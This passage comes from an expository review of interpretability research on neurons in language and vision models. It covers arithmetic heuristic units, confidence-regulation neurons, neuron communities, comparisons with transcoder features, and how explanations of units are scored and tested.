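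Farazi and colleagues could not fix a habit if no weighted sum picked out the places where it started, or if the habit did not show at a single word, as with errors in a circuit's timing. Two of their programs needed a pair of units in different layers, with the early one passing a marker to the late one. A unit's condition can be as sophisticated as "after 'output' in a list of ports" only because earlier layers have already done most of the recognition, as with the water in unit 483's formula.

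### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic provides the best evidence that training alone produces rule-like units. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the important parts of Llama3-8B, they replaced one part's activations with those from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. When they set everything else to its average activation, the circuit formed by these important parts preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

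Many of these units follow a simple numerical pattern. One fires for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the two numbers in the problem falls in a certain range or is even. Nikankin and colleagues call such patterns heuristics, and matched 91% of the most important units to at least one.

Units can together produce the right answer even when each one also promotes many wrong answers. Suppose one unit promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results that end in 8, and a third promotes results from 140 to 160. Only 158 gets support from all three, so the model outputs 158.

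The 91% figure is somewhat generous, because the researchers drew up their list of patterns after looking at the units and counted a match when the overlap between a unit's strongest prompts and a pattern passed 0.6. The ablations are better evidence, because they test whether the labels predict which problems the model will do worse on. Switching off all the units with one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. In a different test, ablating units whose heuristics matched a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of non-matching units. In Pythia, ablating 25 matching units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined.

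Llama3-8B's mistakes show that its answers depend on how strongly units favor particular numbers, which a rule such as "if the result is between 150 and 180, favor those numbers" does not specify. Problems the model got wrong had more matching units on average than problems it got right, but those units added slightly less to the correct answer's score.

Whether these conditions are compound depends on the vocabulary, as it did for "grue". "The result is between 150 and 180" is one short condition, but it would take an enormous formula in a vocabulary that could only name the two numbers in the problem. Units that respond to just one of the two numbers are often intermediate steps, which write information for later layers to use instead of raising the scores of particular answers.

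### Units that change the model's confidence

For some units, the action is clear but the condition is hard to name. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied units in the last layer that have large output weights but hardly favor any word over another. Training usually penalizes large weights, so these units presumably do something useful.

They affect the model's confidence indirectly. Before a model turns the residual stream into a score for each word, it rescales the stream to a standard size. These units write along a few directions that have little direct effect on the scores, but writing there makes the stream larger, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in it. The scores move closer together, and the model becomes less confident.

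For example, if three possible next words have scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the scores changes the probabilities to about 67%, 24% and 9%. The same word is still the most likely, but by a smaller margin.

To check this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set units to their average activation, once with the rescaling free to change and once with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen units in GPT-2 Small, holding the rescaling fixed made no significant difference. For six of the suspected confidence units, it removed much of the effect. They found similar units in several other models with up to 7 billion weights. They also found a second kind of unit, which moves every word's score up or down according to how common the word is. This shifts the model toward or away from the prediction it would make without the context.

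A feature-detector label for such a unit would have to be something like "the model may be too confident". Such a label is possible because the confidence units do respond to circumstances. When a passage repeats itself, for instance, they make the model less certain that the repetition will continue. But the label describes what the unit's firing is useful for. Someone who only read the passages that activate the unit would have trouble arriving at this label, and someone who listed the words the unit promotes might conclude that it does nothing. These units are therefore good evidence that a unit's description should include its action, but they are not evidence for compound conditions.

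### Addition with 28 units

The arithmetic heuristics suggest that a single unit may not be enough to implement a whole rule. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, examined a smaller group in more detail, consisting of 28 units in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer. The model uses them both for ordinary sums and for questions such as "what month is six months after August?". August is the eighth month, so the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

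The researchers confirmed the intermediate sum by moving activations between prompts. When they copied the part of the model's state that holds the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying the state from a question about months into a sum often made the model output the intermediate sum. This worked in 63% of cases even for questions about months that the model had answered incorrectly, so in many of its errors the addition was right and the conversion to a month was wrong.

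Ablating the 28 units lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and ablating all the other MLP units in the layer lowered it only to 86%, and most of that loss came from sums of two large numbers.

Each unit's activation repeats as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The model represents the sum on several circles at once, like clocks with different numbers of hours. On a clock with five hours, 22 is at 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Each unit with that period contributes an arrow along its own fixed line across the clock face, and its activation sets the arrow's length. These arrows add up to one that points at the correct hour. If one unit's arrow points east and another's points north with equal length, their sum points northeast, which neither unit could produce alone.

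The individual units are also some of the clearest examples of compound conditions. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 units have one set of input weights that responds to the starting point and another that responds to the number to add. In unit 8887, one set responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The unit multiplies the two responses, so "six hours after 15:00" satisfies its condition and "six hours after 16:00" does not. Researchers can see this AND in the unit's workings, whereas Mu and Andreas could only infer their formulas from where a unit fires. For ordinary addition, however, both sets of weights in all 28 units respond to both numbers.

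Feucht and colleagues and Nikankin and colleagues describe closely related models, and their accounts partly overlap. For example, "the result is even" is a heuristic in one account and a period of 2 in the other. The accounts differ in how much a single unit means by itself. A heuristic supports its own set of answers regardless of what other units do, but a unit that pushes east on a clock face helps to identify an hour only in combination with other units. Both descriptions could be right for different units, since one study covers half of the model's layers and the other a single layer.

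Making a verb agree with its subject also takes a group of units. Arora and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B chooses "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence, including when another noun separates the subject from the verb, as in "the secretaries near the cars". Roughly one hundred units control this choice but do not reproduce it perfectly. When about 200 were left unchanged and all other MLP units were set to their average activations, the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms was almost the same as in the full model. A unit that appears at two places in a sentence is counted twice, so the number of different units may be lower. The test also compares only two forms of one verb, which is a small part of what the model has to predict.

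### Searching for groups without choosing the task

In the studies of arithmetic and grammar, researchers picked a task first and then looked for the units behind it. Shilov and colleagues reversed the order in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of units that work together, then asked what each group does. Their method has four steps:

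1. For each of ten million prompts, estimate how much every unit affects the model's favorite next word, and keep the top five units in each layer. The estimate is |h × ∂log p/∂h|, where h is the unit's activation and p is the probability of that word. A unit scores highly if it is active and a small change in its activation would change the probability a lot.
2. Connect two units if they appear together in these lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
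3. Use a standard algorithm to divide the connected units into communities. Do this at six levels of detail, because some behaviors need larger groups than others, and keep communities of up to 128 units.
4. Test the communities on ten million new prompts by ablation.

A community explains a prompt, within a given set of layers, if it passes three tests. Removing the community must change the prediction substantially. Removing nearly all the MLP units in those layers must also change it substantially, since otherwise the layers do not matter for that prompt. Keeping only the community in those layers must leave the prediction almost unchanged. In the second and third tests, the researchers never remove the model's 17 "always on" units, each of which is among the most important units for more than a fifth of all prompts.

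Shilov and colleagues use KL divergence to measure how much a model's prediction changes. The divergence is zero if the probabilities of all next words stay the same. If the model was certain of one word, a divergence of 0.05 would mean that the word still has a probability of about 95%, and a divergence of 5 would mean that its probability has fallen below 1%.

Their main example is a community that handles the word "an". It includes six units, in six layers from layer 2 to layer 14, that favor words starting with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the full model's top prediction is "essential", but it changes to "crucial" when the community is removed. Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six units produced a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random units usually changed almost nothing. When the researchers kept these six and four always-on units but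 removed the other 86,006 units in the same layers, the median was only 0.053.

The six units are not enough on their own to predict the word after "an", because the model's attention and all its other layers were still working. The experiment shows only that nothing else in the MLPs of those six layers matters much for this prediction. There are also exceptions, such as "to give you an", where the model predicts "example" without the units, probably because the phrase is so common.

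### Redundant voting

The researchers then tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing the six units, again ablating everything else in the six layers except the always-on units. The table gives the average KL divergence for some of these combinations.

| Units kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| all but the units in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| all but the units in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
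| only the unit in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| only the units in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| none | 4.56 |

The unit in layer 14 produces most of the effect when it is the only one left, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which the units contribute unequally to the same result and several combinations of them are enough to produce it.

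Redundancy limits what we can learn from a standard ablation. Someone who switched off these units one at a time would conclude that none of them has anything to do with "an". Although ablating one unit can show that it matters, finding no effect does not show that its description is wrong. The same problem affects any test that judges a formula by whether removing its unit changes the answer.

Some groups work differently. One community copies a name from earlier in the text, and removing a single unit from it raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Among the 28 addition units, those with the same period supply different parts of one arrow, so the full rule belongs to the group because no member could apply it alone. In the "an" group, at least one unit can nearly apply the rule alone, and the others make the result more reliable.

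### How much the groups cover

The discovered communities explain 10.3% of new prompts in at least one layer. This falls to 8.7% when a single community must explain at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it must explain at least twelve. To test how much of this could be chance, the researchers shuffled units between communities within each layer, keeping community sizes and each unit's frequency the same. In a smaller run, the shuffled communities explained about 3% of prompts, compared with about 10% for the real ones. The communities are therefore not due to chance alone, but they leave most predictions unexplained.

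Small groups may still explain some of the missing 90%. The search looked only at the last word of each prompt, so it could not find units that cooperate across several words. It also assigned each unit to only one community at each level of detail, although a unit may belong to several. But it is just as possible that many predictions depend on hundreds of units with small effects, in which case no short list of units would be enough.

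A language model sorted the communities by what they do. Common phrases such as "each other" made up 42% of them. Another 20% lowered the probability of particular words, including a pair of units that makes "fraction" less likely. Grammar accounted for 3% of the communities but 15% of the prompts that the sorted communities explained. Fact retrieval, copying from the text and calculation made up 4% of the communities in total. The labels are approximate, but they suggest that most of the rules this search can find are simple wording patterns, with arithmetic as an exception.

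### Units and learned features

If a rule needs a group of units, a researcher could study the group directly or train a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder to combine units into new features. Earlier comparisons favored learned features for tracing circuits, but Arora and colleagues found that two changes in method removed this advantage. Previous studies had measured what an MLP layer writes to the residual stream, which mixes its units together. Measuring the units' own activations instead made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. A better way of estimating each unit's importance closed the remaining gap, and circuits of units then needed no more parts than circuits of learned features.

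People still find learned features easier to recognize, at least in image networks. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 481 participants. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or a learned feature, next to nine that did not. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first set, so guessing would score 50%. In the two experiments that best controlled for shortcuts based on the type of object, participants scored 85.1% for learned features and 76.2% for units in one network, and 81.5% and 77.1% in the other. Scores for learned features improved in deeper layers, while scores for units showed no reliable trend.

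This is solid evidence about how coherent the images look, but the comparison favored learned features in one respect. For each unit, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most, extracted ten features from the layer's activations on those images, and tested the feature that was most often the strongest. A feature that covers only part of what activates a unit is likely to look more uniform than the unit. The experiment also tested only strong activations in two image networks, so its results may not carry over to language models.

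In language models, how units compare with transcoder features depends on which activations are sampled. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a unit's strongest activations were about as easy to distinguish from other text as those of a transcoder feature. When they sampled from the full range of activations, the units did noticeably worse than the features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a small gap in interpretability.

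Learned features have their clearest advantage over units in detecting very specific things. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the best-matching feature or unit fired most strongly on the phrase itself. Transcoder features did so for 75.6% of the phrases, and units for almost none. Shilov and colleagues nevertheless found many communities for common phrases. The two results can both hold if a phrase usually depends on several units together, none of which is specific to it.

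However, many transcoder features are the close copies of single units mentioned earlier. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. The 28 addition units also have such copies. Ablating the copies' contributions lowered a transcoder-based model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Making a transcoder larger did not uncover many more dependable features. Of the million features in one transcoder, only about 22,000 reappeared when the researchers retrained it from a different random start. This is about the number of units in the layer it imitated, counting positive and negative activations separately.

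The remaining features may still be useful. When a Gemma model translated the Russian word for "red", three units in one layer were active, and each also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder combined two to four units at a time into features specific to red. A rule spread over several units would look like this, although Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such combinations as single features.

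Sometimes a unit is too large to treat as one piece. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits a unit's weights into several "vocabulary channels", each concentrated on a small set of related words. The method uses only the weights, without running the model on text. Removing one channel from a unit's input weights reduced the unit's response to passages matching that channel and largely preserved its response to others. This is what one would expect if the unit's condition is a list joined by OR and removing a channel deletes one item.

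The channels also predicted what activates a unit better than features from sparse autoencoders did. In one layer of Llama, 71% of the channels passed the test, compared with at most 49% of the autoencoder features. The comparison is not entirely even, because the autoencoders were trained to describe the residual stream rather than the weights of individual units. Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the descriptions of each unit's channels into one longer description. In direct comparisons, these combined descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on the passages that activate the unit most. For many units, a list of several conditions and actions is therefore more accurate than one label, even when the unit's strongest activations all seem to be about the same thing.

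## What makes an explanation of a unit correct

An explanation can be accurate about when a unit fires and wrong about what its firing does. It can also fit every input that someone has checked and fail on the next one. Whether it is correct depends partly on how much it claims. Unit 483, the water unit from Mu and Andreas's image network, could have an explanation in any of four forms:

| Form | Example | What it leaves open |
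|---|---|---|
| One label | water | whether anything else makes the unit fire |
| List of labels | water; river | how the items combine, and whether anything stops the unit from firing |
| Formula | (water OR river) AND NOT blue | how strongly the unit fires |
| Program | code that takes a picture and returns the unit's activation | whether the network follows the same steps |

Each form claims more than the one above it, which makes it more useful if it is right and easier to prove wrong.

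### What a list leaves out

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each unit in a language model a list of descriptions. It collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the unit's activations, sorts them into five groups of similar passages, and has a language model describe each group. For one unit in GPT-2 XL that earlier work had marked as possibly having a single meaning, the descriptions covered quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

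To score a description, the researchers had a language model write passages that fit it. They then measured how often such a passage activated the unit more than a random passage did, so a description no better than chance would score 0.5. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a unit's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an older method that produces one description per unit.

That comparison favors the new method, because only the best of its five descriptions counts. When the researchers gave units descriptions that belonged to other units, the best of five still scored 0.65. The average score of the five real descriptions was also 0.65, about the same as for the single description. The advantage of a list should be that it covers more of what the unit does, but this test doesn't measure whether the five descriptions together account for the unit's firing.

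*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of explaining a unit among several AI agents. One agent drafts long descriptions of the unit, another splits them into separate conditions, and a third groups similar conditions. A fourth rewrites one condition from each group up to five times and keeps the version that best predicts the unit's activations. Rewriting raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51. However, the main comparison was with the same method without rewriting, so it doesn't show that lists of conditions beat single descriptions. Some of the gain may also be due to chance if the final score uses the same texts as the selection, because the method chooses from up to 40 candidates.

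One of their examples shows what a list leaves unspecified. An earlier method described unit 12085 in layer 5 of Llama as responding to the names of certain U.S. cities, including Corvallis and Rolla. The new list has three conditions: the word "Rolla", the name of a town known for some institution or event, and the name of any town in the world.

If any one condition is enough, the third makes the other two redundant, and the unit should fire on "Paris" in any sentence. If the conditions describe stronger and weaker responses, it should fire most on "Rolla" and less on "Paris". If a town name is necessary but not sufficient, it may not fire on "Paris" at all. The list is compatible with all three readings. A formula would have to specify OR or AND, and a program would also have to specify the strength of the response.

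Both methods start from passages that activate the unit, so neither looks for exclusions. They could find "water" and "river" but would be unlikely to add "not blue".

### Covering and excluding

A correct explanation should cover the inputs on which the unit fires and no others. For the unit that fires only on pets, "dog" is too narrow because it leaves out other pets, such as cats, and "animal" is too broad because it includes wild animals.

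A good measure should penalize both mistakes, and Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 common measures do. They took labels known to suit a unit and altered them in two ways. In one test, they made the label too narrow by deleting half of the places where it applied. In the other, they made it too broad by adding random places until it applied twice as often. The table shows how often the score fell, as it should, for six of the measures.

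| Measure | Fell when label was too narrow | Fell when label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| share of the unit's firing that fits the label | 99% | 0% |
| share of the labeled inputs that make the unit fire | 46% | 100% |
| share of all inputs predicted correctly | 24% | 70% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| correlation | 99% | 100% |
| correlation, half on top activations and half on random inputs | 88% | 60% |

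Showing people only a unit's strongest images, as Bau and colleagues did, gives the measure in the first row, so it can't detect a label that is too broad. The third measure fails for units that rarely fire. If a unit fires on 1% of inputs, the explanation "it never fires" is right 99% of the time.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that passing these tests is only a minimum. They also compared the measures on units whose function they already knew, such as the output unit for a particular class. Correlation was best at ranking the right label above wrong ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1, while IoU scored 0.81. They suggest that IoU loses information by treating a unit as either on or off.

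### Simulation scoring

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the units of GPT-2 XL. It scored each description by having GPT-4 predict the unit's activations from it and correlating those predictions with the real activations. This method, called simulation scoring, needs no labeled dataset and can be applied to any explanation written in words. OpenAI reported over 1,000 units with a score of at least 0.8, which it interpreted to mean that the description accounts for most of what strongly activates the unit.

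The weakness is in the choice of passages. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that each score used the five passages with the unit's strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a unit fires only on "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but only a passage containing "2001" would reveal it. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the explanation would almost always get a perfect score. For the same reason, the last measure in the table often misses labels that are too broad.

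Huang and colleagues therefore looked for errors deliberately. They took 300 random explanations from those scoring at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the unit fired. They also searched a large collection of text for words that made the unit fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them.

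The units fired on 64% of the examples that fit their explanations, and the explanations covered 50% of the examples on which the units fired. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random units. One unit, explained as "days of the week", fired on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday.

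These explanations are clearly informative, but many are wrong about half the time. The 50% figure may be somewhat harsh, because the researchers counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 had written its explanations from strong activations. The 64% figure is harder to attribute to the choice of threshold, because if a unit doesn't respond at all to an example that fits its explanation, the explanation is too broad at any threshold.

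It is also easy to miss that an explanation in ordinary language is too broad. One explanation in the set is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the unit should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues conclude that explanations might be better written in a formal language, such as a programming language. A formula avoids this ambiguity only if its labels are clear.

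### Predicting new inputs

An explanation should also hold for inputs other than those used to write it. The explanation of the curve detectors met this standard when the units responded to drawings quite unlike the photographs the network was trained on. An explanation based only on existing examples may not hold for new inputs, because the examples can share a property unrelated to why the unit fires.

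*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this test into a method for image networks. The method groups the pictures that activate a unit most and finds labels for each group. An image generator then makes new pictures from each label, and the method measures how many of them raise the unit's activation into its top 1%. For unit 162 of a ResNet-18, the original pictures suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", and gave no good reason to choose between them. Only 26% of the generated pictures of small round beards raised the activation that high, compared with 98% of those of curly coats.

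In a ResNet-50, the method's labels passed for 73% of generated pictures on average, compared with 58% for the best rival method. The method then discards labels that do worse than average and recalculates the average, which gives 86%. This step is bound to raise the average, so 73% is the fairer number to compare with 58%, though the method also leaves out units without a clear preference.

The test also checks only whether pictures that fit the label activate the unit. A unit that responds to all dogs would presumably respond to pictures of poodles, so "poodle" would pass. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests on generated inputs generally favor labels that are too narrow, because nobody knows which other pictures the label should have covered. Ji and colleagues' test therefore complements a test on a unit's strongest activations, which favors labels that are too broad.

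### Matching the causal role

An explanation can pass all these tests even if the network doesn't use the unit in the way the explanation suggests. Ji and colleagues describe a unit in ResNet-50 that responds mainly to cats' eyes. When they ablated it, accuracy fell mostly for cats and related animals, as one would expect if later layers use the unit's firing as a sign of a cat.

Huang and colleagues tried a more exact test on GPT-2 XL by copying activations from one prompt to another. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If the unit carries the year, replacing its activation on this prompt with the one it had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

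They ran tests like this on groups of units with explanations about numbers, verbs, times or places. The tasks included converting miles to kilometers, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capitals. On most tasks, copying the units that GPT-4's explanations picked out changed the answer no more often than copying the same number of random units. The exception was numbers, where the explanations did better than chance. Copying units whose activations tracked the relevant words changed the answer far more often on every task. In the first layer, copying the 20% of units that tracked the words most closely produced 80% of the effect of copying the whole layer.

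This is strong evidence that the explanations were a poor guide to which units matter, but weaker evidence that the explanation of any particular unit is wrong. Huang and colleagues never found a task where changing one unit changed the answer, but the answer can stay the same even when the unit's explanation is right, as with the six redundant units that handle "an". A fair causal test has to change all the units that have the same function, or measure small changes in the scores of possible answers instead of checking only whether the answer changes.

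### Brevity and overfitting

An explanation of a unit should be short as well as accurate. A list of every input and its activation would be perfectly accurate but too long to use. A shorter explanation is also less likely to fit accidents in the data. For example, "planted fields" is shorter than "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field", and it also implies that the unit will respond to rice paddies.

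A formula search has the opposite tendency, because the score nearly always rises as the formula grows. As the algebra for unit 483 showed, adding a concept with OR raises the score exactly when its ratio of new hits (places where the unit fires) to new false alarms (places where it doesn't) is higher than the current IoU. Take a unit that fires at 100 places:

| Formula | New hits | New false alarms | IoU |
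|---|---|---|---|
| pitch | 40 | 20 | 40/120 = 0.333 |
| pitch OR court | 25 | 10 | 65/130 = 0.500 |
| pitch OR court OR igloo | 3 | 1 | 68/131 = 0.519 |

"Court" adds 25 hits, which is good evidence that it belongs in the explanation. "Igloo" adds only three, but its ratio of 3 is well above the current score of 0.5. Adding it therefore raises the score whether the unit responds to igloos or just happened to fire in three photographs that contained one.

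Such accidents are common when a search has many concepts to try. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 places. The formula "pitch OR court" covers 95 of them, and the unit fires at 35 of the other 905. A concept that covers four of those 905 at random raises the score only if the unit fires at two or more of the four, and the chance of that is a little under 1%. With 1,000 unrelated concepts of this size, about eight would raise the score by luck, and the search would pick the best of them.

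Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing the formula on data that the search has not used. If the search added "igloo" by chance, the term will probably bring only false alarms on new photographs, and the score will fall. If it brings three hits and one false alarm again, it probably belongs. But new photographs from the same source can share its bias. If most igloos in the collection stand next to a playing field, "igloo" will pass on both halves of the data. Only an unusual picture, such as an igloo by itself, would show whether the unit responds to the igloo or to the field.

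Another remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each concept. With a penalty of 0.02, "pitch OR court" scores 0.460 and the version with "igloo" scores 0.459, so the search leaves "igloo" out. With a penalty of 0.01, the scores are 0.480 and 0.489, so it keeps "igloo". The data don't determine which penalty is right. A penalty also removes rare concepts even when the unit really responds to them, because a rare concept can't add much to the score. Held-out data can distinguish a rare concept from an accidental one, so it is the better remedy when there is enough of it.

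A different measure can also reveal the problem. Makinwa and colleagues found that as formulas grew from one concept to ten, IoU generally rose while detection accuracy generally fell. La Rosa and colleagues recommend reporting several measures together because each misses some errors. This is sensible, but applying several measures to the same photographs can't replace testing on new photographs.

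### Replacing a part with its program

The strictest test is to replace a part of the network with its explanation and see whether the network still works. Vague wording or an omitted case then affects how well the network works. The explanation must also predict how strongly the part responds, not just whether it does.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this with written explanations in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They trained a transcoder to imitate one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and collected an explanation for each of the transcoder's 32,768 features. Another language model read each feature's explanation along with a passage and predicted the feature's activation. When the researchers replaced the real activations with these predictions, Pythia did about as badly as it did with the layer's output set to zero.

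False positives were the main reason. Only 32 of the features are active at any point in a text. Predictions that are right about 99% of the inactive features would still switch on about 330 by mistake, ten times as many as should be active. The actual figure was around 80%, which gives about 6,500 false positives. The researchers adjusted the predictions so that features fired as rarely as they should, but this also switched off many features that should have been active. An explanation that seems quite good for one unit can therefore be useless when explanations of the same quality are used to predict thousands of units at once.

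Explanations written as code have done better, though for a different part of the network. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, studied attention heads, which determine how much each word in a text draws on the words around it. They summarized a head's behavior on simple children's stories and had an AI model write a Python function to predict the head's attention from the text alone. After one round of corrections, they compared each head with every program in the collection and chose the best match. The collection cost about $150 to produce.

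In the best case, replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by only 16%. On six question-answering tests, the models lost little accuracy with up to 30 or 40% of their heads replaced. But when the researchers used programs for the wrong type of head, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

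Some of this success comes from heads that contribute little to the models' performance. Hayes and colleagues also switched heads off in the same order in which they had replaced them. On the question-answering tests, switching heads off in GPT-2 did about as little harm as replacing them with programs, until about half the heads were affected. In TinyLlama, the two methods had nearly the same effect until about a third were affected. The perplexity results are more convincing, because in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B replacing heads with programs worked better than switching them off at every level.

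In 96% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama, the best program for a head had been written for a different head. This may be because many heads do similar things, such as attending mostly to the first word. But choosing the best of hundreds of programs carries the same risk as choosing the best of 1,000 concepts. The programs also replace only the pattern of attention, and the network still computes the information that attention moves.

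*Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is more directly relevant to the debate about units. Its method, VisionLogic, rebuilds an image classifier's final decision from rules over the units in the classifier's last hidden layer. It gives each unit a threshold, so that "unit 1878 is on" is either true or false. A picture's explanation is the list of units that are on, joined by AND. The rule for a class uses OR to join all the combinations found in that class's training pictures.

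These exact rules overfit, since a new picture often has a combination of active units that never occurred in training. Geng and colleagues therefore relaxed them. For each class, they rank the units by how often they are active, and they assign a new picture to the class in which its active units rank highest on average. The table gives the results on 50,000 photographs.

| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy with rules | Same answer as network | Conditions per picture | Conditions per class |
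|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 80.9% | 57.8% | 62.2% | 9 | 567 |
| ConvNet | 83.8% | 67.3% | 72.1% | 34 | 825 |
| ViT | 81.1% | 65.0% | 70.5% | 43 | 1,077 |
| Swin | 81.5% | 64.6% | 69.7% | 54 | 1,227 |

Keeping 70 to 80% of the original accuracy is impressive with 1,000 classes to choose from, and it shows that much of the information in these units survives when each one is only on or off. But the version that works is a ranking, so the result doesn't show that the network decides by logical rules. The class explanations are also too long to read, since even the shortest average in the table is 567 conditions per rule.

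VisionLogic also leaves the units in place and replaces what happens after them, so the original network still computes whether unit 1878 is on. Programs for attention heads replace the heads themselves, but a head isn't a unit. None of these studies replaced a single unit with code that calculates its activation from a picture or a text and then ran the network with that code. Farazi and colleagues did the reverse by writing programs into units.

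The closest results for single units are mixed. Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums did only slightly better than always predicting the unit's average activation. Tigges and colleagues' simulator did better, but only for strong activations, and it worked from a written description rather than a program that people can check line by line.

Testing a formula this way would require turning its yes or no into a number, such as the unit's average activation in each case. It would also require comparing the result with those from switching the unit off, holding it at its overall average, and using a formula written for another unit. Replacing one unit may change too little to show a difference, so the test would work best on a group of units with the same function. The six units for "an" would be a good start, because their effect is large and their condition is simple.

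### Whether two explanations can both be correct

Two explanations of one unit can both be correct if they answer different questions. OpenAI gives the example of a unit that fires on periods. Its firing might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences. "Fires on periods" describes what activates the unit, so it is compatible with either effect, and the unit could have both.

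They can also be different wordings of the same condition. "(Water OR river) AND NOT blue" gives the same answer for every picture as "(water AND NOT blue) OR (river AND NOT blue)". The two are equally correct descriptions of when the unit fires, but they differ as accounts of how the network computes the result, because the first applies the exclusion once and the second applies it twice.

Two explanations that predict different things for some possible input can't both be completely right, even if they agree on every input in the dataset. Geng and colleagues found that covering a fox's ears with random noise switched off unit 1878, and so did covering the top of a church. They noticed that both are triangular. "Fox's ears OR church tops" and "triangular shapes" fit that evidence equally well, but they predict different responses to the sail of a boat. If the unit fires on the sail, the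 first explanation is incomplete, and if it doesn't, the second is too broad. Testing the unit on a picture of a sailing boat would therefore help settle when it fires, though philosophers could still disagree about what it represents.
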